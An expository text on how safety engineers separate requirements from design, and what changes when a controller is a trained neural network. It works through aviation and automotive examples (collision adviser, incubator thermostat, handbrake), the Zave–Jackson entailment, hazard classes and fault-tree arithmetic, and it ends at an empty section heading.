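# Separating what a learned controller must do from how it does it in safety requirements

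## Safety-critical controllers and learned models

A safety requirement states what a machine must do, or must never do, to keep the people around it from harm. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and nuclear plants write these requirements before they choose the parts and the algorithm that will meet them, and they work hard to keep the requirements separate from those choices. This practice developed around machines in which a person had written every rule. Some newer machines contain neural networks and similar models, which learn their behaviour from data or by trial and error, and no engineer has written down the rules they follow.

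A controller is the part of a machine that directs its physical action, in a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A collision-avoidance adviser in an airliner tracks nearby aircraft, calculates whether one is about to come too close, and shows the pilot an instruction to climb or descend. The adviser does not move the control surfaces itself, but a pilot with half a minute to react will normally follow it, so a wrong instruction can be as dangerous as a jammed rudder.

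*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm their users, the public or the environment. The adviser clearly meets this definition. Whether a device is safety-critical depends on its use. A thermostat in an incubator for premature babies is safety-critical, while the same thermostat in a living room mostly is not. Established engineering methods have a strong safety record with such systems, and a learned component in an airliner has to match it. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for jet airliners in 2022. At that rate, a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

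No system has zero risk. Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe once its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. The tolerable level depends partly on negotiation among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military service.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

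A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the collision adviser, one hazard is that two aircraft are closing on each other at the same height and neither pilot has an instruction to move. The harm would be the collision. A *failure* occurs when a part stops doing what it was built to do, such as when a radio receiver stops working or a processor returns meaningless output. Failures often cause hazards, but a hazard can also arise while every part is working.

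A *requirement* is a statement of what must be true in the world once the system operates, without reference to the system's internals. For example, "Two aircraft that carry the adviser must not come closer than a stated distance" is a requirement. The *design* is the choice of parts, structure, algorithm or trained weights that meets the requirement, including which radio to use, and whether to use a formula and which one. The *specification* connects the two by describing how the system must behave at its boundary for the requirement to be met, such as which instruction it must give for certain readings, and within how many seconds. Software engineers have defined the relation between these statements exactly, but these plain definitions are enough to follow how a project runs.

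*Verification* checks that a system or part meets its specification. *Validation* checks that it serves its purpose or, as the National Academies explain it, that the builders built the right system. An adviser can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if its specification calls for an instruction twenty seconds before the closest approach, and the software delivers one every time, it passes verification. But if pilots take longer to respond than the people who wrote the specification assumed, the aircraft may still come too close, and the adviser fails validation.

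### The V-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of a safety-critical system as a letter V. They start with a hazard analysis, identifying the dangerous states the system could enter and estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it could do. They decide how to remove or reduce each danger and turn those decisions into safety requirements. Then they work down the left arm of the V. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, this arm starts with requirements on the whole aircraft. Engineers refine these into requirements on each system aboard, and then on each item, meaning a single piece of software or hardware.

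The collision adviser shows how a design decision at one level becomes a requirement at the level below. The aircraft-level requirement is to keep clear of other traffic. The system-level requirement is to give an instruction early enough for an ordinary pilot to carry it out. At the item level, the programmer may be required to divide the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed and raise an alert when the result drops below 25 seconds. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 6/900 of an hour, or 24 seconds, left, so the alert sounds. Whoever plans the system decides to base the alert on time rather than distance, and the programmer must implement that decision as a requirement.

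At the foot of the V, people write the code and build the hardware. The right arm goes back up through the same levels, as engineers verify the item against the item requirements, then the system against the system requirements, then the aircraft against the aircraft requirements. Projects start with requirements partly because an error costs far less to correct there than after the parts exist. Engineers give each part an assurance level based on what would happen if it failed, and that level determines how much rigour the part receives. Real projects return to earlier steps more often than the V suggests, and some teams now run development and operation as one continuous cycle.

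Traceability, the practice of linking every statement to the one above it, connects the levels of the V. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report for an aerospace research consortium whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, describes the accepted aviation standards as requiring explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace down to the source code. Reviewers follow the links down to confirm that some piece of code implements each requirement, and up to confirm that each piece of code has a requirement behind it. The upward check reveals unintended functions, because their code links to no requirement.

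### How engineers make a learned component

A learned component is a part whose input-output behaviour engineers have fitted to data or to a reward instead of programming it. The usual form is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

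$$\text{output} = f(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n + b)$$

One common choice of $f$ turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this, stacking layers would gain nothing, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. Redman and colleagues draw a small example with three inputs, three inner layers of six units each, and two outputs. Every unit connects to every unit in the layer before it, so the network has 18 + 36 + 36 + 12 = 102 weights. Networks that process camera images have millions or billions of weights.

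The weights typically begin as random numbers. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the answer they want, such as a photograph with the label "pedestrian". They feed the inputs through the network and score the outputs with a loss function, a formula whose value grows as the outputs move away from the wanted answers. An optimisation procedure then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and nudges the weight that way:

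$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step over the whole set of examples many times.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards instead of a list of right answers. It receives a description of the current situation and outputs an action. The environment, normally a simulator, then moves to a new situation and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the total reward over time. Redman and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that earns a positive reward for steady, level flight at cruising altitude and a negative one for straying outside set limits. The result is a policy, which maps situations to actions. The engineers have specified what counts as good flying through the reward, and the optimisation has found some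 way to earn it.

A model can do well on its training examples and badly elsewhere, so engineers divide their data. They adjust the weights on a training set, compare candidate models on a second set, and keep back a test set until the end to estimate how the chosen model performs on inputs that were not used to build or select it. Machine-learning practitioners call the second set the validation set, but this use of the word is unrelated to validation in the V. From here on, "validation" alone has the safety engineers' meaning. The test score is only an estimate. The National Academies warn that even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee anything about a model's performance on new inputs. Statistical theory.supplies bounds on the error, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

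After testing, the engineers freeze the weights and install the model. The car industry adds trials on a closed course, where testers control the conditions, between simulation and public roads. If the team finds problems at any stage, it collects more data and trains the model again.

### Where the model may operate, and whether it goes on changing

American airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. Redman and colleagues observe that, for a learned component that reads a camera image, the list of those conditions is open-ended. It includes rain, ice, dust, odd viewing angles, a scratched lens and a sensor that has drifted with age. Engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the makers intend a system or component to work. For a self-driving car, the domain includes the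 region, the types of road, the speeds, the weather and the local traffic law, and the car may operate only within it. For a collision adviser, it might give ranges of altitude and closing speed.

The idea applies to conventional software too, but it matters more for a learned model. A programmer can read the alert rule above and work out what it will do at an unplanned closing speed. For example, the closing speed is negative when the two aircraft are flying apart, so the programmer can see that the rule needs an extra clause. Nobody can read a trained network this way. According to the National Academies, nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that coverage is hard to define for images or laser scans because each input consists of so many numbers that every example lies far from every other. The domain that engineers specify may therefore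 differ from the domain that the data support.

A system must also check that it is still inside its operating domain. A car limited to motorways in daylight and good weather can find its position by satellite, but it needs a camera to judge fog. If the camera's software is itself learned, its errors can cause the car to misjudge whether it has left that domain.

All of this assumes that the model does not change in service. The FAA separates "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed once they enter service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting while they operate. An assessor can examine a learned system in a fixed form. Its makers may gather data in service and train a better version, but each new version goes through assurance before anyone flies with it. A learning system may change after an assessor approves it, so the assessment would have to cover the process of adaptation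 itself. The FAA treats that as a topic for research. Redman and colleagues had already concluded in 2020 that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to models trained during development.

Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a policy on rewards in a simulator and then freeze it like any other network, so the technique does not by itself put a system in the adapting class. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) addressed reinforcement learning only recently, in draft guidance that was open for comment until 12 August. In what follows, "learned component" always means one with frozen weights, and "learned controller" means a learned component whose output directs, or directly advises, the action of a physical system.

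Freezing the weights makes the model repeatable, so the same input gives the same output on properly working hardware. The model can still be hard to predict, because a slightly different input can produce a very different output, and reading the weights does not show where this happens.

### When nobody has written the algorithm

The FAA locates the problem at the bottom of the V. In ordinary development, a designer derives each lower requirement from the one above and can give reasons for it. With a trained network, no argument leads from the item requirements to the weights, and the weights do not trace back to the requirements. A reviewer of the hand-written collision rule can ask whether the threshold of 25 should be 30, but a network that gives the same advice may have no single weight that corresponds to that threshold. Redman and colleagues note that engineers can print out all the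 weights and connections, but the printout does not describe the intended behaviour.

People still choose a learned component's number of layers, its training examples, and its loss or reward. These choices shape the rule that the finished model follows, but none of them is that rule. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) took the position that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development, and one European proposal redraws the V-model as a W to include training. The FAA still expects the developer to take responsibility for how the system performs, whether or not anyone there can explain a particular output.

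Whether a controller is programmed or learned arguably matters less than it seems. The requirement on the collision adviser concerns the distance between two aircraft and does not specify a formula. It can be met or missed whether a programmer or an optimisation procedure produced the advice. On this view, trained weights are one more design, and a practice that leaves the design open should accommodate them.

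Engineers may have been able to leave the design open in a safety requirement only because someone further down the V-model would write the design and someone else would read it. The requirement never had to ensure safety on its own, since at each level a person could look at how the part worked and notice what the requirement had left out. Nobody writes out how a learned controller works, so this check is mostly gone, and it is unclear whether engineers can still specify what such a part must do without specifying how.

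## What makes a statement a requirement and not a design

The best way to tell a requirement from a design is to look at which part of the world the statement is about. Engineers often use the slogan "what, not how" instead, but it is hard to apply. As Easterbrook (2004) points out in *What are requirements?*, what counts as "how" for a system becomes "what" for its parts, and customers sometimes have good reasons to demand a particular "how". For example, a customer whose maintenance staff know only Java can reasonably insist on software written in Java.

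### Requirements concern the world outside the machine

The software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this idea into a theory of requirements in the 1990s. They distinguish the *machine*, the computer-based device the project will build, from the *environment*, the part of the real world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a teaching page based on their 1997 paper, also separates two grammatical moods. An indicative statement, such as "an unheated incubator cools down", describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. An optative statement, such as "the infant stays warm", describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it.

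Zave and Jackson use these distinctions to define three sets of statements:

- $R$, the requirements, are optative statements about the environment that express what the customer wants.
- $W$, the environmental assumptions, are indicative statements about the environment. Zave and Jackson call them domain knowledge.
- $S$, the specification, consists of optative statements that a machine can carry out directly, because they concern only what happens at its boundary.

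The engineers have finished the job when the specification and the assumptions together entail the requirements:

$$S, W \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. If the machine behaves as specified ($S$) and the world is as assumed ($W$), the requirement must hold. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. $S$ and $W$ must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from contradictory statements.

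The formula has no term for the machine's internals. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements, not just the most important thing. Under the formula, a team may meet $S$ with handwritten code, an electrical circuit or trained weights.

### How a machine can meet its specification and violate the requirement

An automatic handbrake, the running example in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, shows why $W$ matters. A driver wants the brake to release when she sets off and to hold the rest of the time. The controller cannot detect what she wants, but it can read the engine speed. The engineers might therefore specify that the controller sets the brake command to "off" whenever the engine-speed reading is "up". To show that this specification meets the requirement, they must assume that the reading matches the real engine speed, that the brake releases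 on command, and that the engine speeds up only when the driver wants to set off.

The last of these assumptions is false. Van Lamsweerde notes that engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. If that happens while the car is waiting on a hill, a controller that follows its specification will release the brake.

An assumption can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook describes a door lock that opens when someone enters a valid password. The requirement is that only authorised people get in. The lock cannot detect who is authorised, so the engineers assume that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That is reasonable in an office, but in a care home, elderly residents may share passwords because they cannot remember their own. The lock then still meets its specification but no longer keeps unauthorised people out.

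Assumptions differ in how firmly engineers can rely on them. Van Lamsweerde separates physical laws from hypotheses that could turn out wrong, such as "handbrakes are never used below −50 degrees". A third category is expectations about how people will behave, such as a driver pressing the accelerator when she wants to start. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so someone may have to write a procedure for people to follow. The collision adviser that passed verification but failed validation relied on an expectation about how quickly pilots respond.

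Writing out the entailment gives engineers four separate things to check: that the machine satisfies $S$, that $S$ and $W$ entail $R$, that $R$ covers what people need, and that $W$ is true and complete. Testing the machine against its specification covers only the first. Such tests could not have revealed the problem with the air conditioner, because the error was in a belief about cars.

### The four-variable model

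Zave and Jackson leave open how a machine comes to know about the world. Parnas and Madey (1995), who wanted computer systems design to become more like other kinds of engineering, describe a system and its parts as a set of mathematical relations. The *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), written for the FAA, traces Parnas and Madey's model to work on the requirements of the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft.

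The model has four kinds of variable. *Monitored* variables are quantities in the environment that the system responds to, such as an air temperature. *Controlled* variables are quantities in the environment that the system sets, such as the position of a control surface on a wing. Software has no direct access to either. It reads *input* variables, which the sensors and their electronics supply, and writes *output* variables, which other hardware turns into physical effects. Five relations connect them:

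| Relation | What it connects | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | monitored and controlled variables | what nature and the surroundings impose, whatever the system does |
| REQ | monitored and controlled variables | what the system must bring about |
| IN | monitored and input variables | how the sensors turn the world into data |
| SOFT | input and output variables | how the software behaves |
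| OUT | output and controlled variables | how the hardware turns data into effects |

The software is acceptable if, for all values $m$, $i$, $o$ and $c$ of the monitored, input, output and controlled variables,

$$\text{NAT}(m,c) \land \text{IN}(m,i) \land \text{SOFT}(i,o) \land \text{OUT}(o,c) \Rightarrow \text{REQ}(m,c)$$

The monitored and controlled variables must stand in the required relation whenever nature, the sensors, the software and the output hardware all behave as described. This condition has the same form as Zave and Jackson's entailment. For a programmer, SOFT is the specification, REQ is the requirement, and NAT, IN and OUT are assumptions. When engineers write the other four relations, they limit SOFT without choosing an algorithm.

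To use the model, engineers must be able to write IN. For a thermometer, IN takes a few lines. In Lempia and Miller's example, the software receives the Fahrenheit temperature multiplied by 256 as a whole number, so 98°F arrives as 25,088. The electronics may add an error of about 0.08°F and a delay of 0.20 milliseconds. Nobody can write such a relation between a pedestrian and the pixels of a camera image.

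### The incubator thermostat

Lempia and Miller's main example is the thermostat of an incubator for premature babies. A nurse sets a desired temperature range, which must lie between 97°F and 100°F. In colder air, the infant may lose too much heat and its heart may slow. Warmer air may lead doctors to mistake the infant's raised temperature for a fever and order blood tests and a lumbar puncture.

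The thermostat has three modes. It starts in INIT while it tests itself, moves to NORMAL when everything checks out, and goes to FAILED if it detects a fault or takes too long to start. Five rules determine the command to the heater, which Lempia and Miller call the Heat Control:

| Rule | Mode | Air temperature | Heat Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NORMAL | below the desired range | On |
| 2 | NORMAL | above the desired range | Off |
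| 3 | INIT | any | Off |
| 4 | NORMAL | within the desired range, ends included | No change |
| 5 | FAILED | any | Off |

Rules 1 and 2 require the heater to be on when the air is too cold and off when it is too hot. They do not cover a thermostat that is starting up or has failed, or the desired range itself, where the air should be nearly all the time. If the nurse sets 97 to 99°F and the air is at 98°F, a programmer could leave the heater on, leave it off or switch it back and forth every second and still comply with both rules.

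Rule 4 requires no change within the range, so if the air falls to 96.9°F, the heater comes on and stays on until the air passes 99°F. It then stays off until the air drops below 97°F again. The five rules give exactly one command for every mode and temperature, but a small change in wording could make them conflict. If rule 1 applied at or below the lower end of the range, instead of only below it, then at exactly 97°F it would require the heater to be on while rule 4 required no change. Putting the rules in a table makes gaps and conflicts easier to find.

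The thermostat also needs a time limit, because a correct command is of little use if it comes ten minutes late. Lempia and Miller assume that the air in a closed incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F per minute, and that the sensor is accurate to 0.1°F. They allow the temperature to move by no more than that 0.1°F before the heater responds:

$$\frac{0.1\ ^\circ\text{F}}{1\ ^\circ\text{F per minute}} = 0.1\ \text{minute} = 6\ \text{seconds}$$

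The thermostat therefore has 6 seconds to change the Heat Control after the temperature crosses a limit. This time depends on the assumed heating rate. If the heater could warm the air by 2°F per minute, the thermostat would have 3 seconds.

Lempia and Miller call the five rules requirements, but in Zave and Jackson's terms they are a specification, because they describe what the thermostat does at its boundary. The requirement is to keep the air within the desired range and, ultimately, to keep the infant at a safe temperature. The rules use the two ends of the desired range as switching points, but none requires the air to stay within that range. Lempia and Miller record that aim as the rationale for having the thermostat set the Heat Control. The thermostat controls only the heater command, so it can follow every rule while the air turns cold because somebody has left the door open.

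The limit on how fast the air can warm or cool, the accuracy of the sensor, and the limits on what the nurse can enter are environmental assumptions. Sending the temperature as a whole number multiplied by 256 is a design choice, as is giving the nurse a dial or a keypad. The two kinds of statement affect each other. A dial can make it physically impossible to enter a dangerous range, so if the manufacturer replaces it with a keypad, a safe assumption about what the nurse can enter may become false, and the thermostat may then have to check the settings itself.

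The entailment does not hold in this example. The listed assumptions limit how fast the air can warm but set no minimum rate, and Lempia and Miller list no assumptions about the heater. An incubator with a weak heater in a cold room could satisfy every assumption and rule and still leave the infant cold. The rules also let the air temperature drift slightly out of range before the heater responds, so the requirement needs a small tolerance. Both problems are easy to fix, but they show up only when someone tries to derive $R$.

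### What engineers gain from the separation

The first benefit is that the designer can choose the cheapest or most reliable processor, programming language or method of calculation, because the five rules do not prescribe one. Requirements engineers use the term *implementation bias* for requirements that restrict the design unnecessarily. Easterbrook's test for this bias is whether a statement contains anything that the environment does not justify. "Write it in Java" fails the test for most projects, unless the customer employs Java programmers.

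The separation also lets people check the work independently. A tester can use the table of rules to work out the right command for any temperature without seeing the code. Two companies can build the sensor and the thermostat separately because the assumptions and the specification act as a contract between them. Reviewers can also redo the arithmetic. Lempia and Miller add the 0.20-millisecond input delay to a 0.60-millisecond output delay, misread the sum as 0.8 seconds, and conclude that the software has 5.2 of the 6 seconds left, when it has more than 5.999. The error is harmless because it only makes the limit stricter, and readers can catch it because every number is given.

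Requirements written this way also stay valid when the design changes. Air temperature will matter to an infant whatever sensor the manufacturer buys. Lempia and Miller therefore divide the software requirements into a part that reconstructs the temperature from the sensor data, a part that applies the five rules, and a part that sends the command to the heater. A new sensor changes how the software reconstructs the temperature, but not the five rules. The same documents help when a company moves an old system into a new setting, because its engineers can check which of the listed assumptions no longer hold. Lempia and Miller attribute several dramatic failures to reuse by developers who did not know the original assumptions.

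These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from engineering experience. Engineers used a related method on the C-130J transport aircraft, whose avionics had over 1,600 monitored and controlled variables, so the approach can work at full scale. Lempia and Miller rely on textbooks for the claim that good requirements lower costs. Their industry survey found that developers rarely, if ever, used the best of these practices.

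### Why requirements and design become intertwined

Many software engineers doubt that anyone can finish the requirements before starting the design. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons. First, the available technology may force a change in the specification. If a programmer stores a stack, a list from which the program always removes the newest item first, in an array, a block of memory of fixed size, the stack may have a maximum depth that nobody specified. Second, a design can suggest something worth adding. A programmer who builds a text editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine may find that the routine also handles wild cards, and the team may decide to offer them to users. Swartout and Balzer traced both effects in the controller of a machine that routes packages.

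Easterbrook goes further and writes that the separation "cannot really be done in practice". People who try a prototype think of new things they want, and a finished system changes the activity it was meant to support. He illustrates the process with the "twin peaks" model, popularized by the software engineer Bashar Nuseibeh. The project moves back and forth between one peak for the problem (requirements) and another for the solution (design), adding detail to both.

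For large systems, Lempia and Miller likewise advise engineers to write high-level requirements, design the next level, and then write detailed requirements for each component, so that work alternates between requirements and architecture. The incubator's designers worked this way. A fault-tree analysis showed that their first design would need very reliable and expensive parts, so they added an independent monitor that sounds an alarm when the temperature becomes unsafe. The monitor introduced a new goal (to warn the nurse), a new setting for the nurse to enter and a new controlled variable, none of which would have existed if the designers had bought better parts.

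Defenders of the separation reply that the difference between requirement and design depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the machine. Van Lamsweerde notes that they rarely know this boundary at the start. The handbrake could release when the driver presses a button, when she speaks a command, or when the controller infers that she wants to set off, and each option gives the machine different inputs and a different share of the work. For any one boundary, though, engineers can sort the statements. In the incubator, each design decision creates the requirement for the next boundary in:

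| Boundary drawn around | Requirement from outside | Design decision inside |
|---|---|---|
| The incubator | Keep the infant at a safe temperature | Heat the air and use a thermostat |
| The thermostat | Keep the air within the desired range | Switch a heater on and off by the five rules |
| The software | Apply the five rules within 6 seconds | Choose the code and the limits on sensor readings |

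The middle row shows that the five rules are themselves a design from the nurse's point of view. They are written for a heater that is either on or off. A heater with adjustable power would need different rules to meet the same requirement.

The reply deals well with the complaint that one level's "how" is the next level's "what". It helps less with the order of work, because drawing a boundary does not help people foresee what they will learn by building. But the separation does not depend on the order. Easterbrook points out that engineers can write or revise a problem statement at any stage of a project. When a programmer's array limits the depth of a stack, the danger is that nobody records the limit. The team can avoid this by adding the limit to the specification and checking whether the requirement still follows.

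### Derived requirements

Aviation software developers formally record such decisions as *derived requirements*. Under DO-178B, the software standard in force when Lempia and Miller wrote, a derived requirement is one that engineers cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement. It comes from a design decision, and the developers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

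The incubator software must handle implausible sensor readings. Its designers expect air temperatures between 68 and 105°F, which the software receives as numbers between 17,408 and 26,880. They decide to treat any reading outside those limits as invalid. An invalid reading puts the thermostat into FAILED mode, where the heater stays off. No higher requirement dictates these limits. The designers could have accepted readings from 17,000 to 27,000, or roughly 66.4 to 105.5°F. Electrical noise would then be less likely to shut down a healthy thermostat, but the thermostat might keep operating at a dangerously high temperature.

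Both versions meet the system requirements but expose the infant to different risks. A programmer may not know enough about premature babies to choose between them, and the safety assessors could not have considered the choice before it existed. Marking the limits as a derived requirement brings the decision to people who can judge it. It also lets a reviewer who traces the code back to the requirements see that someone added the limits deliberately.

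This record-keeping works only if someone notices that a design decision has settled a question the requirements left open. The programmer who types 26,880 into the code has to pick that number, and so at least has a chance to notice. Training a learned controller settles many such questions as it adjusts the weights, without an engineer choosing the answers or writing them down.

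## Setting safety objectives by asking what happens when each part fails

Safety assessors judge how much a derived requirement matters by asking what would happen to people if a function failed. The worse the harm, the rarer they require that failure to be. The result is a *safety objective*, which states how rare a failure must be or how rigorously the developers must work to prevent it.

The US rule on airliner systems, published in the Federal Register (2024), describes a system safety assessment as a structured process for identifying a design's risks and showing that the systems meet their safety requirements. Aircraft makers usually follow two guides from the engineering society SAE International: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on complying with the rule, the FAA accepts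 the methods in both series of guides.

### The functional hazard assessment

Early in the project, the assessors list functions, such as slowing the aircraft on the runway, rather than parts, such as a brake disc. One function of the collision adviser is to instruct the crew how to avoid nearby traffic. The assessors then ask how each function can go wrong. It can stop or produce a wrong result, with or without a warning to the crew. For each possibility, they work out the effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else at risk, given the phase of flight and the weather. ARP4761A calls this exercise a functional hazard assessment, and the effects it identifies are *failure conditions*.

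An assessor might classify the adviser's failure conditions like this:

| What goes wrong | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser stops and a warning light comes on | The crew look out for traffic and rely on air traffic control | Minor |
| The adviser stops without a warning | The crew take its silence to mean that the sky is clear | Major |
| The adviser gives a wrong instruction without a warning | The crew climb into the path of the other aircraft | Catastrophic |

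If a warning accompanies a wrong instruction, the crew can ignore the instruction, and the effect is much the same as if the adviser had stopped working with its warning light on. The FAA therefore treats the loss of a warning as its own failure condition, and expects applicants to class it as major unless they can show otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic only when nobody notices it, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must meet the safety objective for catastrophic failures.

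Once the assessors have agreed on a class, they read the objective from a table. The FAA supplies the severity classes and probabilities, and ARP4754B adds the development assurance levels:

| Class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
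| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours will accumulate 60 million hours, so a condition this rare has about a 6% chance of happening at least once in the life of the fleet. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Assessors must look at functions together, because two failure conditions that are minor or major separately may be catastrophic in combination.

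The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system-related catastrophes together to occur less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

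$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under this system have been acceptably safe in service. It warns applicants that the number is not an accident-rate target, and that a favorable calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

### How the car industry classifies hazards

Car makers ask similar questions but combine the answers differently. Under ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, they consider each malfunction together with a driving situation and score three things:

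- *Severity* runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- *Exposure* runs from E1, for situations that hardly ever arise, to E4, for those that arise on almost every drive.
- *Controllability* runs from C1, if nearly every driver could avoid the harm, to C3, if fewer than nine in ten could.

The three scores determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (the least demanding) to D. The standard sets the level with a table, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

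Suppose a fault makes the automatic handbrake release on a hill. If the driver is waiting at a traffic light, the car could roll into a pedestrian (S3), and in a hilly town she may wait like this on almost every drive (E4). But she can press the foot brake (C1), so the total is 8, which gives ASIL B. If she has parked and walked away, the possible injury is the same (S3). She may park on a steep hill only once or twice a month (E3), but nobody is in the car to stop it (C3), so the total is 9, which gives ASIL C. The goal "the brake must not release unless the driver wants to set off" gets the higher level, ASIL C.

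The engineers can do all this without knowing whether the brake uses a cable or an electric motor, or how its software works. They do need to make environmental assumptions about hills, parking habits and drivers, and if any of these is wrong, the level will be too. The classification also covers only malfunctions, so it leaves out a brake that releases exactly as specified when the air conditioner raises the engine speed.

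### From the whole system to its parts

An objective for the whole system does not tell the maker of a thermostat how reliable the thermostat must be. Engineers work this out with a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top and ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach individual parts. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For small probabilities,

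$$P(A \text{ or } B) \approx P(A) + P(B) \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$$

The second formula holds only if the two causes are independent.

Lempia and Miller apply this method to their incubator. The hazard is that the infant spends too long in unsafe heat or cold. They class it as catastrophic and borrow the aviation objective of less than 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. In their first design, any of four functions could cause it. The temperature sensor could report the wrong temperature, the operator interface could pass on the wrong desired range, the thermostat could leave the heater on or off for too long, or the heater itself could fail. An OR gate joins all four, and each receives an objective of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour:

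$$4 \times (2 \times 10^{-10}) = 8 \times 10^{-10} < 10^{-9}$$

A thermostat that fails less than once in 5 billion hours would be very expensive, and the project also aimed to make the thermostat as cheaply as possible. The designers therefore added the temperature monitor, whose alarm signals the nurse to remove the infant. A faulty thermostat or heater now harms the infant only if the monitor fails too. Lempia and Miller conclude that the failure probability of the thermostat, the heater and the monitor can each be as high as 10⁻⁵ per hour.

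The monitor does not help with a misleading temperature sensor, because it relies on the same reading. Nor does it protect against an operator interface that passes on the wrong settings. If these two functions keep their original objectives, the new total is

$$\underbrace{(10^{-5} + 10^{-5}) \times 10^{-5}}_{\text{thermostat or heater, and monitor}} + \underbrace{2 \times 10^{-10}}_{\text{sensor}} + \underbrace{2 \times 10^{-10}}_{\text{interface}} = 6 \times 10^{-10}$$

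This design is slightly better than the first, even though its thermostat is allowed to fail 50,000 times as often. The sensor and the interface would still break the FAA's single-failure rule if the incubator were part of an airliner. Lempia and Miller assume that the makers can solve this with two or more sensors and a simple mechanical interface.

The new design also adds requirements. The infant must be out of the incubator within 15 seconds of the temperature leaving the safe range, and the nurse needs 10 of those seconds, so the monitor has 5 seconds to sound the alarm. It must also sound the alarm when the temperature reading is invalid. Otherwise, the earlier decision to switch the heater off after an implausible reading could leave an infant to cool unnoticed.

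The saving depends on the AND gate, which assumes that the thermostat and the monitor fail independently. To cut costs, the designers proposed building the monitor into the thermostat's housing. The safety assessment allowed this only if each could still fail without the other, which might require separate power supplies. If they shared a supply, its failure would stop the heater and silence the alarm together. If the supply failed once in a million hours, the hazard would have a probability of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the objective, however reliable the thermostat and the monitor were.

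Multiplying two hourly failure probabilities gives the chance that both parts fail in the same hour, but the monitor may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. Suppose it has no self-test and a technician checks it every 24 hours, so a failure goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. If the monitor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that it is broken at a random moment is about 10⁻⁵ × 12, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this by the rate of thermostat or heater failures, 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than twice the objective for the whole incubator. This is why the FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden failures where practical, and to prefer automatic detection over periodic checks.

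The tree also depends on the nurse's response, which has no assigned failure rate. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Its assessors assume that the crew will take the required action if the warning is recognisable and the action is not too demanding. This convention is reasonable, but it makes part of the protection in many fault trees depend on judgement.

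### Which objectives depend on the design

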